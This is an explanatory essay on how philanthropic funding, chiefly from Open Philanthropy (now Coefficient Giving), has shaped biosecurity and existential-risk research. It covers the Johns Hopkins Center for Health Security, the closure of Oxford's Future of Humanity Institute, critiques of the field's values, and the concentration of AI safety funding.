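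Much of the spending may have been worthwhile even if Leitenberg was right, since the same laboratories and vaccine programmes are useful in a natural epidemic. That usefulness doesn't make the warnings that led to the spending accurate.

### A new name and a new patron

Biosecurity had private funding before the anthrax letters. The Sloan Foundation began a biosecurity programme in 2000, spent $44.1 million on it and ended it in 2010. Open Philanthropy's (2013) notes on the programme list the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center among Sloan's key grantees. The medical center at the time housed the think tank that moved to Johns Hopkins University around the start of 2017.

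By that time the think tank depended heavily on government grants and contracts. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) explains that the grantmaker gave the center $16 million over three years, mostly without restrictions, because it thought government money took up the senior staff's time and limited how candid they could be. The center's annual budget would rise from $5.3 million to about $8 million, so a single donor would supply about two thirds of it.

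Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme was part of a wider one on global catastrophic risks, and the funder said it thought the center ranked these risks lower than it did itself. Under the grant, the center planned to spend about a third of its money and staff time on them. Open Philanthropy said it was not very worried about the remaining difference, because the two would choose projects together and the center was open to "ongoing input".

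Six months later, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security publishes first working definition* (2017) defined "global catastrophic biological risks" as events in which a biological agent could cause a sudden, extraordinary and widespread disaster that governments and the private sector together could not control. The agent might occur naturally, escape from a laboratory or be used as a weapon. The center said that Open Philanthropy supported the work and that a shared definition could help to "direct resources where needed".

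The definition broadened the risk from an enemy attack on Americans, the concern in 2001, to a catastrophe from any cause that could affect the whole world. This was a more accurate label for a field that had been studying influenza under the heading of terrorism. But the definition set no minimum number of deaths, so specialists could fit a wide range of dangers into it. For example, a fungus expert who commented on it warned about fungi, and researchers at Stanford warned that fragile health systems might turn manageable outbreaks into catastrophes.

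The category also suited a donor who judges dangers by their worst case. In the same period Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, compared the value of preventing extinction with that of preventing smaller disasters. A programme that cuts the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, counting only the eight billion people alive today, and enormously more if future generations count too. They concluded that work on extinction risks can be more cost-effective than ordinary biosecurity even on conservative estimates. The conclusion follows if we accept the inputs, but the chance of extinction is a rough guess that nobody can check against experience, and the result also depends on how much weight future people deserve.

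The center's director had written about pathogens with pandemic potential in 2015, before the grant, and the center itself coined the biological term, so the concern did not come only from the funder. The grant seems to have turned a side interest into a third of the center's work.

Open Philanthropy also funded fellowships. It gave $2.7 million in 2016 to the center's fellowship for emerging leaders in biosecurity, and in 2019 it renewed its support for the center, including the fellowship, with $20.2 million. Its other biosecurity grants include a fellowship at the Council on Strategic Risks and a scholars' programme at Johns Hopkins. People moved between the funder and the organisations it funded. Andrew Snyder-Beattie worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when he wrote about extinction, and by 2019 he was investigating grants for Open Philanthropy, including the center's renewal.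 Jaime Yassif, who had handled the 2017 grant, went to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear and biological dangers. It ran an exercise on the new category at the 2020 Munich Security Conference, and Cameron, Yassif and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Preventing Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* that the exercise would have been impossible without Open Philanthropy's support. By 2023 Yassif was a vice president at the initiative, and one of her co-authors on *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane 2023) had the title "Biosecurity Policy Fellow".

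Small fields often work like this, because few people understand the subject well enough to assess grants. The people who judge the work and those who do it therefore tend to have learned the same way of ranking dangers. The center knew that the idea had not spread far. It published a guide on how to persuade others, *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases* (Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues, 2019). A summary on PreventionWeb says that the category concerned only "a discrete set of scientists and organizations", mainly in Europe and the United States.

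Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since grown. In the spring of 2026 it invited proposals for work on biological risks, on subjects such as clean air, protective equipment and the combination of AI with biology, and for "field-building efforts to grow the talent pipeline". In a message published in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428*, it said that it expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity that year, over twice what Sloan spent in a decade. The federal government still spends far more, but through many agencies with different aims, so a young researcher who wants to work on the worst biological catastrophes in particular has few places to apply other than Coefficient Giving.

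### A trial that found little

If the field depends on alarm, its members should be reluctant to publish reassuring results. A trial published in February 2026 offers a partial test. Many specialists had warned that AI chatbots might help amateurs make dangerous viruses, and AI models had begun to outperform experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models' knowledge helped people with little laboratory experience.

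Researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants got goals but no instructions. The main test was to complete three tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

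Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference is far too small to support a conclusion. Participants in the AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%) and got further through the steps of most tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

AI may still have helped, because the trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real effect. Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. They calculated that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An analysis they added afterwards, pooling all the tasks, suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from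 0.74 to 2.62. So a modest benefit is quite possible, and a very large one looks unlikely for these models and these novices. Hong and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for newer models or for people who are better at using them.

The money came from the Packard Foundation, from Sentinel Bio, which funds pandemic prevention, and from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading AI companies set up. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the ten-member advisory board that authorised publication. Funders advised on the design but did not control it.

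Publication of the result counts against the crudest version of the theory, that people who make a living warning of a danger will hide evidence against it. Hong and colleagues had also registered their main test before they began, so they could not quietly replace it with a more striking one. But publication is a weak test of candour here, because the result did not clearly hurt the trial's funders. A biosecurity funder might have preferred a larger effect. An AI company had little reason to object to a finding that its product gave amateur virus-makers little help, although several AI companies had described this risk as serious. A reassuring trial funded only by biosecurity donors, or an alarming one funded only by AI companies, would be stronger evidence of candour. We also can't tell from one published trial how many others went unpublished.

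The finding also did not put anyone's next grant in doubt. Hong and colleagues conclude that biosecurity policy needs continuous testing of how people use AI in real laboratories. That is sensible advice while the models keep improving, and they could have given the same advice if the AI group had done much better.

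## Existential risk as a university subject

Andrew Snyder-Beattie wrote his comparison of extinction with smaller disasters at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which did more than any other institution to turn existential risk into an academic subject. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, and Oxford closed it in 2024. Cambridge has had a sister institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), since 2012.

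A university can protect researchers from donors by giving them permanent posts and judging their work by standards that donors don't set. FHI offered its researchers short contracts and cared little for Oxford's standards, so its place at Oxford protected it less than one might expect.

### Oxford's three-year project

James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, paid for the first three years of the Future of Humanity Institute out of a much larger gift to Oxford. Anders Sandberg, who worked at the institute from 2006, gives the fullest account of what followed in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), though he admits that his history is not unbiased.

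At first FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. It took money where it could find it, and funders influenced what it studied. The European Union paid for a study of the ethics of human enhancement. Later the reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million for research on whether insurers that rely on the same catastrophe models might fail together. Sandberg complains that staff sometimes had to study less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". Up to 2016 the institute received a little over £4 million, about 60% of it from the Oxford Martin School, which Martin had endowed, and about 20% each from Amlin and private donors.

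Larger grants followed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about the dangers of AI that surpasses human beings. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and promised up to £13.3 million in 2018, together more than three times that £4 million. By July 2022 it had given over $20 million, according to *Future of Humanity Institute*, a reference page on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. Sandberg calls this money unrestricted and its donor "aligned with FHI's mission". Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* describes slightly tighter terms, with the largest parts of the 2018 award meant for a training programme, biosecurity and the governance of AI.

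FHI thus replaced several funders whose interests it only partly shared with one whose interests it shared almost completely. It had already turned towards AI years before the first Open Philanthropy grant. Bostrom began the book that became *Superintelligence* in 2009, and FHI held its first AI conference in January 2011 and had hired two technical AI safety researchers by the end of 2012.

At its peak, just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff. A two-year programme for young researchers brought in recruits from many disciplines. Staff had no duty to teach, but they accepted Oxford's ordinary pay scale and contracts of two or three years. Sandberg guessed that about 30% of them were offered a chance to stay when their first contract ended, according to extracts from his report that Pablo (2024) posted on the EA Forum in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. He defended short contracts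 on the grounds that Oxford almost never dismisses anyone, so they let FHI take chances on unusual people. He thought they also favoured people who loved the work over "careerists".

The philosopher Richard Chappell objected in the comments that such contracts also keep out mid-career academics, especially those with families, who would never give up a permanent job for a temporary one. Sandberg and Chappell described the same selection effect, but only Chappell saw a drawback. An institute whose staff have all risked their careers on its subject will employ few people who doubt that the subject matters. Sandberg came close to saying so when he later wrote that FHI's shared picture of the future may have needed "more constant challenge".

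### The freeze and the closure

According to the closing statement of the Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

The freeze was especially damaging because Open Philanthropy had tied part of its funding to hiring. According to the University of Oxford's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute*, £6 million of the 2018 gift came up front and the rest depended on hiring. FHI could not receive the rest while it could not hire, and Sandberg says that a large part of the grant remained unspent. FHI therefore depended on the faculty as well as its donor, since the faculty controlled whether it could use the donor's money to employ people. The faculty sometimes agreed to exceptions on hiring, and Open Philanthropy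 made a further grant of $3.1 million, which it dates to 2021, through the university for the young researchers' programme.

Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" for FHI's closure. His best-known example is a small grant that took an administrator 308 emails to get into FHI's account, even though the funder and the university had both approved it. When the journalist Tom Ough put detailed questions to Oxford, he received only the statement it had issued at the closure, which he reproduces in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. In it, Oxford said that it regularly considers the best structures for its research, had decided to close the institute after doing so, and recognised FHI's important contribution. The statement does not mention the freeze. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI, and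 Oxford has not contradicted him.

Former staff disagree about who was to blame. Carrick Flynn, who sent the 308 emails, wrote under Pablo's post that "FHI died because Oxford killed it". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an earlier administrator, replied that the breakdown "really was not one-sided" and that the largest cause was probably Bostrom's poor handling of the relationship. Ó hÉigeartaigh had left before the freeze, so his account is more reliable on the start of the quarrel than on its end.

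Ough found evidence for both versions. FHI irritated the faculty with small breaches of the rules, such as using Gmail and travelling without risk assessments. It also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which was badly received. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021, writing that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. In support of the other version, Ough reports that FHI could not accept a philanthropic grant to expand its COVID-19 forecasts, partly because it would have had to hire outside software engineers. Ough's magazine, *Asterisk*, receives money from Open Philanthropy, but his account is harsh on both parties.

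In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a 1996 email claiming that black people were less intelligent than white people. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and concluded that August that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. These events cannot explain the freeze, which began more than two years earlier. Bostrom says the university told him, when he asked, that the email had not influenced the closure.

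FHI most likely closed because the faculty valued articles in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that might change what people outside universities did. The Global Priorities Institute asked similarly large questions within the same faculty, produced more conventional philosophy and outlived FHI. One comparison is weak evidence, but it suggests that the faculty didn't object to the subject. Neither Sandberg nor Ough reports that Oxford objected to FHI's conclusions about extinction or AI.

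### Cambridge's centre

Ó hÉigeartaigh became the first executive director of CSER. Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn also gave it early funding, and charitable foundations, including the Templeton World Charity Foundation, later paid for research projects. Like most British academics paid from grants, CSER's researchers have generally worked on fixed-term contracts.

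CSER seems to have fitted its university better. The economist Partha Dasgupta chaired its management board, and Cambridge presents it as one of its successes. According to the University of Cambridge's *Existential risk*, the centre has advised philanthropic funders and new research organisations, and helped to create a parliamentary group on future generations. It has also added a master's degree. Grants end, but a degree course brings in students who pay fees and expect teaching every year, which makes the subject look permanent to a university.

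CSER specialises in structured expert elicitation, a way of questioning experts that limits their biases, for use when there are too few data to forecast a risk. Cambridge says this method produced *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report on security threats. FHI lists the same report among its key papers. People from both institutes worked on it, so both claims are fair, but a funder adding up the institutes' achievements would count it twice.

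### What the field publishes

In *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and found 3,437.

They then grouped the documents by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works. A shared reference counts for less if many others cite it too. If ten documents in the set cite a book, the book adds only a tenth of a point to the link between any two of them. The researchers removed documents with almost no links to the rest, and then read titles and abstracts to exclude groups that used "existential risk" in some other sense, for instance about a patient's illness. They kept 1,105 documents in ten clusters:

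- foundations
- artificial intelligence
- climate change
- governance
- pandemics
- transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to transcend human limits)
- global resilience and food security
- risk management and mitigation
- reasoning and risk
- emerging biotechnologies

The field published around 10 documents in 2010 and more than 150 in 2023, a growth rate of about 23% a year. AI is the most common topic, closely followed by climate change.

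Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, although it was the first danger of this kind that scientists organised against. This is partly because of the search terms. When Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, nuclear specialists had had their own institutes, journals and vocabulary for decades. A study of a missile treaty that never uses either phrase would not appear. The count therefore shows who has adopted the new label, not how much research each danger receives.

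About 60% of the publications have authors in the United States and the United Kingdom. Software that guesses gender from first names classed about 75% of authors as male, and none of the ten most prolific authors is a woman. Only the pandemic and biotechnology clusters have close to equal numbers of men and women. Many of the most prolific authors work at FHI, CSER, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute or the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe. Jehn and colleagues note that this concentration makes it hard for researchers in other countries to start. They also found no journal that covers the whole field. They recommend new conferences, perhaps new journals, and more effort to recruit women and people from other regions.

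Florian Jehn, the lead author, was gloomier when he commented on the published review. He said that much of the money for catastrophic risk now goes to AI, and that every researcher he had spoken to in the past year or so who worked on other risks was worried about the field's future. He gave the example of ALLFED, which was cutting a large part of its programmes. This is one researcher's account, and Jehn has worked for ALLFED. The review can neither support nor refute it, because it counted publications rather than funding, and papers usually appear years after the grants that paid for them.

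### The techno-utopian approach

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer, a young researcher at FHI, and Luke Kemp of CSER published a paper arguing that one set of values dominated their field. In a later version, *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) call it the "techno-utopian approach" and say that it combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, so adding happy people makes the world better. Strong longtermism holds that in some situations we may have to choose whatever is best for the far future, even if it leaves people alive now much worse off.

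These beliefs lead to very large estimates of the lives at stake. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10^16 future people if humanity never leaves Earth. With that figure, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's one-in-a-million cut in the chance of extinction would save about ten billion lives on average, rather than 8,000. Bostrom's estimates, which include simulated minds and space settlement, run as high as 10^58.

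The beliefs also affect what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens the extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In his typology, never reaching technological maturity is an existential catastrophe, so a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology falls into the same category as extinction in a nuclear war next year. Cremer and Kemp think most people would find this strange.

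Cremer and Kemp offer three kinds of evidence that the approach is unrepresentative. Only 23.6% of philosophers in one survey favoured consequentialism, the wider family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. Most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, largely on money from very rich donors. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unusual view may still be true, but argue that scholars who advise governments on behalf of humanity should not rely on one view that few people hold, because it may lead them to recommend responses that do more harm than the original risk.

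They therefore recommend that researchers state their moral and factual assumptions openly, and separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the question of what makes extinction bad. They also want researchers to borrow methods from established fields such as disaster risk reduction, which looks at people's exposure and vulnerability as well as at the hazard. Finally, they want a wider public to judge which risks are worth taking, through deliberation as well as surveys.

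The claim of dominance seems right for the definitions and the famous books, but less so for the literature as a whole. Authors in the climate and pandemic clusters often mention existential risk only in passing, and many use the phrase more loosely than Bostrom does. Kemp also co-wrote the bibliometric review, so its call for more diversity is not independent support for his argument, though anyone can check its public data.

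The evidence on representativeness is thin. The views of a transhumanist association's members don't show what everyone else thinks of transhumanism, and Cremer and Kemp say that nobody has surveyed the wider population on it. If unpopularity among philosophers disqualified a moral theory, it would disqualify most others too. Democratic deliberation is also difficult because only living people can take part, and they have an obvious motive to neglect the future people longtermists worry about. A public process might still weigh future people's interests better than a few donors would, but that claim needs an argument. The proposed separation of facts from ethics also has limits, since somebody must decide how much loss makes an event a catastrophe before anyone can study it.

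Extinction would kill everyone alive, which is terrible on almost any moral view, so concern about it does not depend on the techno-utopian approach either. The critique matters most when a field ranks extinction far above disasters that would kill hundreds of millions, or treats technological stagnation as a loss comparable to extinction.

### The warnings about funding

In an EA Forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer (2021) described what happened before she and Kemp published their paper. They had shown drafts to more than 20 reviewers, about half of them chosen because they would be sceptical. Many engaged fairly with the arguments, but others, often senior scholars in the field, tried to stop publication, largely for fear of offending important funders. Some told the pair privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could cost them money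 from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper, and that they did not know whether the fears about funding were justified.

Grantmakers replied in the thread. One wrote that he would not hold the criticism against the pair or their institutions in any funding decision. Another wrote that whoever had warned them "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of smaller donors, said the fund was interested in paying for critiques. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, said he was sorry and offered to fund critical work himself.

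The paper and these replies are public, but the warnings were private. Cremer named nobody and did not claim that any funder had threatened them. Her account is believable, partly because she volunteers that the fear may have been mistaken. Even a mistaken fear can silence people, and here the pressure came from colleagues trying to protect the field's income. Several readers thanked her privately and asked her not to attach their names to arguments they agreed with. The nuclear analysts who censored themselves described much the same behaviour, though their donors included arms makers and hers were philanthropists who said they welcomed criticism.

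The grantmakers' promises helped because they made open retaliation embarrassing, but they could not cover less visible decisions, such as whom an institute hires or whose proposal seems promising. Some commenters also thought the paper was weak because it covered too many topics and relied too much on assertion. One argued that a funder may rightly stop paying someone who consistently makes bad arguments. That is reasonable in principle, but the funder's own advisers will usually judge whether a critique of its ideas is bad, and a rejected critic cannot tell whether they disliked her reasoning or her conclusion.

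## One dominant funder, and a second that collapsed

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has been by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety for most of the past decade. When one funder is this dominant, researchers it turns down have fewer places to apply. It also supported the Future of Humanity Institute and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and it was one of the funders that Cremer's reviewers were afraid of offending. For nine months in 2022 it had a rival with similar ambitions, the FTX Future Fund, until the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund went bankrupt.

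### Where the money comes from

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to look for the charities that do the most good per dollar. Its partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, grew into Open Philanthropy, which became a separate organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

Moskovitz made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook, and Tuna gave up her job as a reporter in 2011 to work out how to give it away. According to a profile in Forbes India, she interviewed hundreds of experts and ignored the advice many of them gave her to fund causes she felt passionate about. By late 2025 the couple had given away more than $4 billion, the largest share of it to global health, and had about $21 billion left.

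Their giving on AI began about ten years earlier with $1 million for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit in California. In 2017 their foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit, and in 2021 Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, a new AI company whose founders promised to put safety first. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved the Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million by that November, into a non-profit vehicle to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Their philanthropy still gains if Anthropic prospers, but they no longer gain personally.

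Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (developing trained people and organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. It was expanding quickly because its staff thought AI capable of transforming society might arrive within a few years. They also expected a wave of new donations, much of it from people with shares in AI companies, and thought grantees should prepare for it.

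Coefficient Giving became dominant with little competition, because few other philanthropists took the dangers of AI seriously when it started. It has since looked for other donors. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, they gave at least $300 million on its advice in the two years before it was renamed, but most of that went to global health.

### From idea to grant

Coefficient Giving chooses causes by asking how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little other philanthropists spend on it, and how much difference more money would make. In global health, it can compare grants by calculation. Forbes India reported that every dollar granted had to do as much good as giving $2,000 to an American who earns $50,000 a year. Grantmakers can estimate how much good malaria nets do from data on illness and death.

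Grantmakers have no such data for catastrophes that have never happened. Coefficient Giving (2025) said that it finds formal calculation less useful for goals such as reducing the risk of catastrophic bioterrorism. It relies more on intermediate goals and qualitative comparisons, and ranks proposals against one another. This is hard to avoid, but it means that an AI grant depends much more on the grantmaker's own judgement than a malaria grant does.

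Coefficient Giving's staff find most AI grants through their own research, and also publish calls for proposals on set subjects. One grantmaker investigates a proposal and recommends an amount. Since a reform in 2026, a typical grant has needed active approval from only one other person. Twelve days after his first conversation with Coefficient Giving, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received approval for an initial $10 million to set up an institute that would draw leading mathematicians into AI safety.

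Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that researches how to make AI systems reliably follow human intentions. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* puts the time from first conversation to confirmation at six weeks. Of the total, $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only initial funder, which makes Resolution even more dependent on one donor than FHI was in its later years.

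Coefficient Giving increasingly decides what should exist and then looks for someone to build it. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found AI safety organisations, with a list of initiatives it would like to fund. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees "almost like subcontractors". His remedy is to stay open to any proposal that is good enough, whether or not it fits the funder's plan, but that is harder for staff who are also looking for founders to carry out a plan.

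### What it turned down

Coefficient Giving says it will keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", to prioritize its most important bets. Other refusals have come from the donors. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes", worth less than 5% of its yearly grants, and would not enter new ones for now. It said the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

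Berger explained the change on the EA Forum in *An update from Good Ventures* (2024). He apologised to the grantees and said Good Ventures would not fund work on whether digital minds could matter morally, a subject his staff had wanted to explore. Commenters said that work on wild animals and invertebrates had also lost funding. A forum member later started the thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, noting that neither organisation had published a list of the losses. Rethink Priorities, a research group, replied there that Good Ventures had paid for much of its recent work, including studies of the welfare of shrimp and farmed insects. Another foundation had agreed to support the insect work through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding.

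Moskovitz answered critics in the comments under Berger's post. He said he spent some energy on almost every area that Good Ventures funded, which was hard to justify when he lacked conviction; his explanation had little to do with money. He had thought about insect welfare for a long time, remained unconvinced, and preferred that someone who cared about it take over. He had deferred to his advisers "for a really long time, until it became too much".

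A donor is entitled to that view, and it's more candid than most foundations' explanations. But in a field with one main donor, his view can determine whether a subject gets any funding. Whether AI systems can suffer is arguably a larger question than many that continued to be funded, and researchers lost support for studying it without anyone having shown that their work was bad. In October 2025 Good Ventures partly reversed the decision, again allowing grants for work on digital minds and, case by case, for a wider range of projects in right-of-centre AI policy.

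The most persistent critic in the thread was Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong. He had worked for years on projects meant to bring in other funders, including Lightspeed Grants, a scheme to help several donors distribute money. He complained that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund these projects and had repeatedly discouraged him from working on them. He said that after six months of delay its staff told him they would pay only for LessWrong, and that they had not asked how much the rest would cost. He held Open Philanthropy "largely responsible" for how centralised the field's funding had become.

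Another commenter thought the refusal was sensible. Lightspeed helped to distribute money from Jaan Tallinn, who also backed the Cambridge centre, so he seemed the natural person to fund Lightspeed, and a scheme that depended on Open Philanthropy's money would not have been very independent. Habryka agreed that the refusal was "not a crazy decision" but put more weight on the discouragement. His account is one side of private conversations, and he had lost money by the decision, but Moskovitz did not dispute it. Moskovitz wrote that he was sorry to hear that staff might have dissuaded Habryka, and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for lost time.

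Moskovitz also accepted Habryka's report that people at Open Philanthropy had become more cautious after the 2024 decision. He wrote that there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", which he had not intended and would try to reduce. Grantmakers, too, may therefore hold back proposals they expect a donor to dislike, and applicants are unlikely to notice.

### Measuring the concentration

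Berger agreed with his critics on one point, calling the field's heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk". The best public figures on the extent of that reliance come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by Manifund, a platform for small public grants that is also on the list. The figures below are from the version of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars. The staff column gives Manifund's count or estimate of full-time AI safety posts.

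| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 18 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | 1 |
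| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 | 2 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | 140 |

Coefficient Giving's share of the 2025 total is 409/566, or about 72%. Economists often summarise concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of all the shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

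The Herfindahl index, which measures concentration, would be 1 if one funder gave everything and 0.1 if ten funders gave equal amounts. For 2025 it is about 0.54, of which Coefficient Giving's share accounts for 0.52. That is equivalent to slightly fewer than two equal funders. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 0.18. In 2026, Coefficient Giving is expected to provide 54% of the funding and the index to fall to about 0.33, equivalent to three equal funders.

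The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving comes from two of its public funds, one of which gave $85 million and is not only for AI. Leaving that fund out lowers the share to about 67%. But the public database omits some grants, including the $160 million for Resolution in 2026. Manifund took Longview's $60 million from a post by a member of its team, and Longview's later total for all its causes was over $75 million. With any of these changes, Coefficient Giving still supplied at least about two thirds of the listed money.

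The 2026 column is much less reliable because it mixes announced plans, targets and extrapolations. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but it had not published a list of them by November. If the foundation is excluded, Coefficient Giving's share is 62%. Longview's $200 million was a target in recruitment material that it has since taken down. Macroscopic's "up to $100 million" also covers causes such as animal welfare.

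The table counts some dollars twice, because Coefficient Giving finances BlueDot Impact, which makes small grants of its own, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. It omits other money, such as government grants and what AI companies spend on their own safety staff. A researcher with a university post or an offer from one of those companies depends less on Coefficient Giving than the table suggests.

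Even so, a grantee with several funders may get almost all its money from one. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research institute FAR.AI thanked five principal supporters for funding commitments it received in 2025. Longterm Wiki, an unofficial database, lists Coefficient Giving's part as $28.7 million in *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* (2026). If that record is right, the other four together gave only a small share of the more than $30 million.

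The table also understates how hard it is to approach these funders uninvited. Only six of them take general applications, according to Manifund, and those six expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the total. Coefficient Giving's calls for proposals make more money available, but only for subjects it has chosen. Macroscopic does not answer most proposals, and Astralis accepts no unsolicited ones.

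### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Tallinn has financed since 2019, is the oldest sizeable alternative to Coefficient Giving, whose specialists investigate proposals. SFF instead asks a changing group of part-time recommenders, twelve in 2026, to judge the same pool of applicants separately.

Each recommender estimates how much good each additional dollar would do for every applicant, up to the point where more money would be useless. These estimates form a marginal utility function. The recommenders discuss their estimates and revise them. Software then simulates giving each recommender part of the budget and sending each next dollar to the applicant where that recommender expects it to do the most good. The funder decides how far to rely on each recommender and may add grants that the process did not endorse. According to the Survival and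 Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*, the design favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable.

Suppose four recommenders each direct $1 million. Three think a project is worthless and the fourth thinks it is the best in the round. A vote would reject the project, but under SFF's process the fourth can give it a large part of her million. The estimates also prevent accidental overfunding, because a recommender expects her next dollar to a project to achieve less once another recommender has paid for half of what it needs.

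SFF nevertheless focuses on much the same risks as Coefficient Giving now does. Of the $34 million SFF recommended in 2025, about 86% went to AI and 7.5% to biosecurity, judging by what the grantees do. All other global catastrophic risks received about $160,000, or 0.5%. These grants therefore do not ease Jehn's worry about colleagues who study other risks.

Within AI, SFF does seem to make different choices. Its grants in 2025 averaged about $390,000, against roughly $1.8 million in the two Coefficient Giving funds. Tallinn says he wants to fund efforts to restrict AI, including speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the recommenders, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that he had given low priority to training programmes because he expected others to favour them. He preferred groups trying to influence the policies of governments and AI companies,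 and theoretical research outside the mainstream. Two funders support a wider range of work than one funder with twice the money when a recommender looks for what the others will miss.

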